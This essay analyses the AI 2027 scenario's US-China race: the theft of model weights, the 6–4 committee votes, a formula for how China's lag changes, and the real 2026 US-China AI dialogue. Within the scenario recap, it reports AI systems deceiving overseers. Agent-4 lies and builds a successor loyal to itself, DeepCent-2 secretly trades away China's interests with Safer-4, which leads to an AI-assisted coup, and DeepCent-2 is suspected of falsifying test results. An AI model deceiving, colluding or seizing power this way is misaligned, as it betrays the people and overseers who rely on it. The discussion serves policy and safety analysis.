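In the AI Futures Project's account of the theft, an insider, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, provides administrator access to about 25 servers running the model. The attackers extract the encryption keys and copy about 4% of the weights, or 100 gigabytes, from each server, at no more than one gigabyte per second so that the traffic doesn't stand out. If all 25 servers sent data at once, they would use up to a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity. Sending it from one server at a time would take about 40 minutes, which still fits within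 the two hours the whole operation takes.

At the time of the theft, OpenBrain has reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, which protects against insiders and the best criminal gangs but not governments. After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In the security clearances that follow in May, people who sympathise with AI safety also lose their places, for fear that they might leak. The theft therefore indirectly removes some of the staff most likely to object when Agent-4 turns out to be deceptive.

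### The vote and the two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. The company's leaders fear that a pause would give China the lead and, with it, control over the future.

In October a committee of company and government representatives hears the same argument. Opponents of a slowdown add that America would lose its lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with missiles, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. If the same ten people vote, only two need to switch sides. DeepCent is equally close in both endings, so its lag can't explain the difference. The AI Futures Project attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and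 the members' own fear of misalignment.

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes and Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary fears that American AI could overthrow his government, and his safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

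In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and get the model shut down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. In November the President transfers the chips of rival American companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%.

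By December, DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain's current model, Safer-1, but not with the earlier Agent-4. OpenBrain first passed a multiplier of 20 between June and August, so DeepCent may still be months behind OpenBrain's earlier progress. In January, Safer-2 matches the October version of Agent-4, and by February OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150.

The narrow gap with the US puts the same pressure on China. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. The Party orders a quick fix that everyone present hopes will work, but it fails.

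The US government refuses to limit AI whether it is ahead of China or level with it. It rejects Chinese overtures in August 2027, when DeepCent is two months behind, and in the race ending it rejects a pause when DeepCent is three months behind. In the slowdown ending, the two sides are level in December, but they reach no agreement because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the other's promises. In February 2028, Safer-3 gives the President several options, including a deal, and he chooses to race.

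A treaty comes only in July 2028, negotiated by the AIs. DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China, and trades away Chinese interests for a share of the resources in space. The public treaty commits both countries to new chips that can run only a jointly designed AI, which will enforce the terms. The same mechanism also enforces the secret bargain, and in 2030 an AI-assisted coup removes the Communist Party from power.

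### How the lag changes

In August 2027, AI makes DeepCent's research 10 times as fast and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast. The lag might therefore seem certain to grow, but it doesn't have to. DeepCent stands in August where OpenBrain stood in June. In one month at 10x, it makes ten months' worth of ordinary progress. OpenBrain was also at 10x in June, so it covered the same distance in a month, and DeepCent stays two months behind. In general:

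monthly change in lag = 1 − (China's speed now ÷ OpenBrain's speed when it stood where China stands now)

Let U(t) and C(t) be OpenBrain's and China's progress at time t, in months of ordinary research, and let u and c be their speeds. The lag L satisfies C(t) = U(t − L). Differentiating both sides gives c(t) = u(t − L) × (1 − L′), so L′ = 1 − c(t) ÷ u(t − L). China's lag therefore can't grow by more than one month per month, even if its progress stops completely.

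The calculation assumes that both projects would progress equally fast without AI, so a 10x multiplier means the same speed for each. *AI 2027* doesn't state this assumption, and it may overstate DeepCent's pace, since DeepCent has fewer chips for experiments. If DeepCent's unaided pace were 80% of OpenBrain's, its 10x would count as 8x and the lag would grow by 0.2 months every month. Neither the formula nor the multipliers include progress from additional compute.

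The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in time stays constant. If OpenBrain's speed rises steadily from 10x in June to 25x in August, it makes about 35 months of ordinary progress in those two months, compared with about 16 months of progress in the two months before June.

The table shows what happens if DeepCent's speed stays constant from August, when it is two months behind. The 5x and 2x speeds are illustrations and do not come from *AI 2027*.

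| DeepCent's speed | Monthly growth of lag at the start | Lag in October | Lag in November | Time to catch OpenBrain if it stopped in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0 | 2.7 months | 3.2 months | 3.5 months |
| 5x | 0.5 months | 3.2 months | 3.9 months | 7 months |
| 2x | 0.8 months | 3.6 months | 4.5 months | 17.5 months |

Even at 10x, the lag starts to grow, because DeepCent is now covering the period in which OpenBrain was speeding up. DeepCent would have to reach 25x by October to stay two months behind. *AI 2027* puts it two months behind in October and three in November. If both figures were exact and a month apart, DeepCent would have made no progress in between, so they are presumably rounded.

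The last column is the most relevant to a pause. If OpenBrain stopped, DeepCent would catch up in two months only if it could speed up as quickly as OpenBrain had, with about half the compute. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain needs about three months to get back to the October level of Agent-4. At a constant 10x, DeepCent would narrowly fail to overtake it in that time, and at 5x it would fall far short. Unless China can keep accelerating, the two-month gap therefore understates how long America could pause without losing its lead.

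### Removing one assumption at a time

The next table gives estimates of how the lag would change without each assumption. All values except the first are rough calculations from the scenario's figures.

| Assumption removed | Lag in August 2027 | Effect on the American decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | Votes of 6–4 in either direction |
| Merger | 3–4.5 months, with half the compute | A three-month slowdown might keep the lead |
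| Theft | 6 months or more | A three-month slowdown would keep the lead |
| Early start | 3–4.5 months, if the merger comes a year later | Much the same as with no merger |
| Hardened security | 4–4.5 months, if attacks halve DeepCent's speed | Sabotage could buy time for a pause |
| Tianwan site | 2 months | Little, unless Washington considers missiles |
| Willingness to race | Grows by a month each month if China stops | Depends on whether officials believe China has stopped |

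The estimate for the merger starts from DeepCent's progress in the six months after the theft. At first DeepCent is no more than about a month behind, roughly the time it needs to get Agent-2 running well. By August it is two months behind, so it has averaged between 67% and 83% of OpenBrain's speed at the same stage. That is impressive with about half the chips, though it is partly because a spy was still sending DeepCent algorithmic secrets.

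Without a merger, DeepCent might have half as much compute. If its speed also halved, it would be 4–4.5 months behind in August. If its speed scaled with the square root of its compute, it would be 3–3.5 months behind. With a quarter of the compute and a proportional loss of speed, the lag would be five to six months, nearly as long as without the theft. So the merger matters more than it appears to from August alone, when its effects have already built up.

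Stealing Agent-2 reduces DeepCent's lag all at once. DeepCent was about six months behind in mid-2026 and would presumably have stayed at least that far behind without the theft. But while the leader is accelerating, a large lag is easier to keep from growing than a small one. To stay six months behind in August, DeepCent would only have to match OpenBrain's February speed of 3x, whereas it needs 10x to stay two months behind.

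Even without the February theft, Beijing could steal a model later. If it stole Agent-4 in September, its lag would be close to zero just before the committee voted. Officials could therefore rely on a six-month lead only if they knew the current gap and trusted OpenBrain's security.

The timing of the merger matters because merging takes a year. If Beijing waited until August 2027, when the speed of AI research alarms both governments, the merger would finish in August 2028, after superintelligence has arrived in both endings. A late merger would also leave more Chinese chips unprotected when the United States attacks in February 2027. A later takeoff, in the 2030s, would favour China.

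Security also affects the vote by leaving missiles as the most likely means of stopping DeepCent. American cyberattacks still slow it by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% in February 2028. If DeepCent's lag would otherwise stay constant, a 25% slowdown would add about a week to it each month, and a 40% slowdown about 12 days. Cyberattacks would probably have a larger effect on unprotected data centres, and someone on the committee could then propose a pause while sabotage held DeepCent back.

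These estimates mostly support the idea that theft sets the size of the lag and pooled compute determines how fast it grows afterwards. The two aren't fully separate, because the stolen model also speeds up DeepCent's research. The site hardly matters, because the formula would give the same answer if DeepCent had the same chips and defences at several places in western China.

In the scenario, China asks for a joint pause more than once and would accept one, but it won't stop alone. If it did, its lag would reach four months by October and the American case for continuing would weaken, but American officials would have to find out that China had stopped and believe it.

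### Belief in a rival, and rivals at home

Officials might race because they believe China is close, whether or not it is. In *AI 2027*, a false report that DeepCent is two months behind would have the same effect on the committee's vote as a true one. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, so the scenario may itself have strengthened the belief in Washington that China is close.

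Once a government has organised a race, it may find other reasons to finish it if the original reason disappears. Fear of a German bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because its original purpose had gone.

In the race ending, the belief that DeepCent is close behind is enough to explain events up to the vote, even if that belief is mistaken. Belief alone can't explain the slowdown ending, where DeepCent does draw level and its AI is strong enough to bargain with Safer-4. A mistaken belief would also be harder to maintain if Chinese companies kept releasing models that outsiders could test, although secret models would leave room for exaggeration.

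Competition from other American companies would also give OpenBrain a reason to keep going, even without China. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals are 3–9 months behind. OpenBrain's detour in the slowdown ending lasts about three months, so the closest rival could catch up if OpenBrain slowed down alone. The rivals could also have enough compute to continue, since Dean expects two or three American companies to each have 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027.

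In reality, the leading American companies have been about two months apart, much closer to one another than China is to them. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter from AI laboratory staff asking the government to intervene. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less cautious competitors. The laboratories therefore wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

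The American government can order American companies to stop, as it does in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, but it can't give DeepCent the same order. In July 2027 of that scenario, the trailing American companies even ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down. Domestic competition is probably enough to explain why no company pauses on its own, but China better explains why Washington doesn't make all of them pause.

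### The argument over slowing down in 2026

Politicians in 2026 used China as a reason both to continue the race and to cooperate. When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Two months later, Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

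A country that is behind, as China is in *AI 2027*, gains more from a joint slowdown than the country ahead, so Xi's support for coordination isn't proof that he fears AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says the real-world gap makes talks difficult because America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A much larger American lead might make Washington more willing to slow down, but it might also make a deal seem less necessary.

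People who wanted a slowdown also had to answer the objection that China would cheat. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs and code, and check how the companies used their chips. The proposal needs no new monitoring technology.

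Inspectors would see the methods that the companies most want to protect, so inspections could reduce China's lag even if nobody stole any weights. Washington might accept that risk during a long pause but probably not during a short one. A merged Chinese laboratory would at least give inspectors fewer places to visit, unless Beijing kept another laboratory secret.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

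At the September summit the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence". Beijing kept using "artificial intelligence", although Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes its foreign ministry as saying it respects the American wording. The next round was due in November.

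The White House gave no starting date for the US-China communication channel on AI incidents and didn't define which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

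Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

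As of 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the governments were setting up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more than that, but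 he gave it in a television interview, and it included no way to check that either side complied.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome as an agreement to establish basic safeguards. This description may be too strong, because The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. There is no public record of a separate meeting of the AI dialogue in November.

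American limits on chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day of the summit. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule could put Chinese companies that rent these chips further behind, but the dialogue does not limit how fast either country develops AI. In *AI 2027*, Washington makes the same choice in August 2027, when it tightens chip controls and turns down treaty talks.

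The real governments did start talking earlier than those in the scenario, where American diplomats begin to consider what a treaty might look like only when AI is already making OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast. An exchange of testing methods could matter later even if it doesn't slow anyone down. In June 2028, in the slowdown ending, American diplomats suspect that DeepCent-2 is misaligned and offer China a set of tests. China has older models run them in its own data centres and gets a clean result, but the Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 falsified it. If the two governments had already agreed how to run such tests and who could watch, they would have had a better chance of settling whether DeepCent-2 was misaligned.
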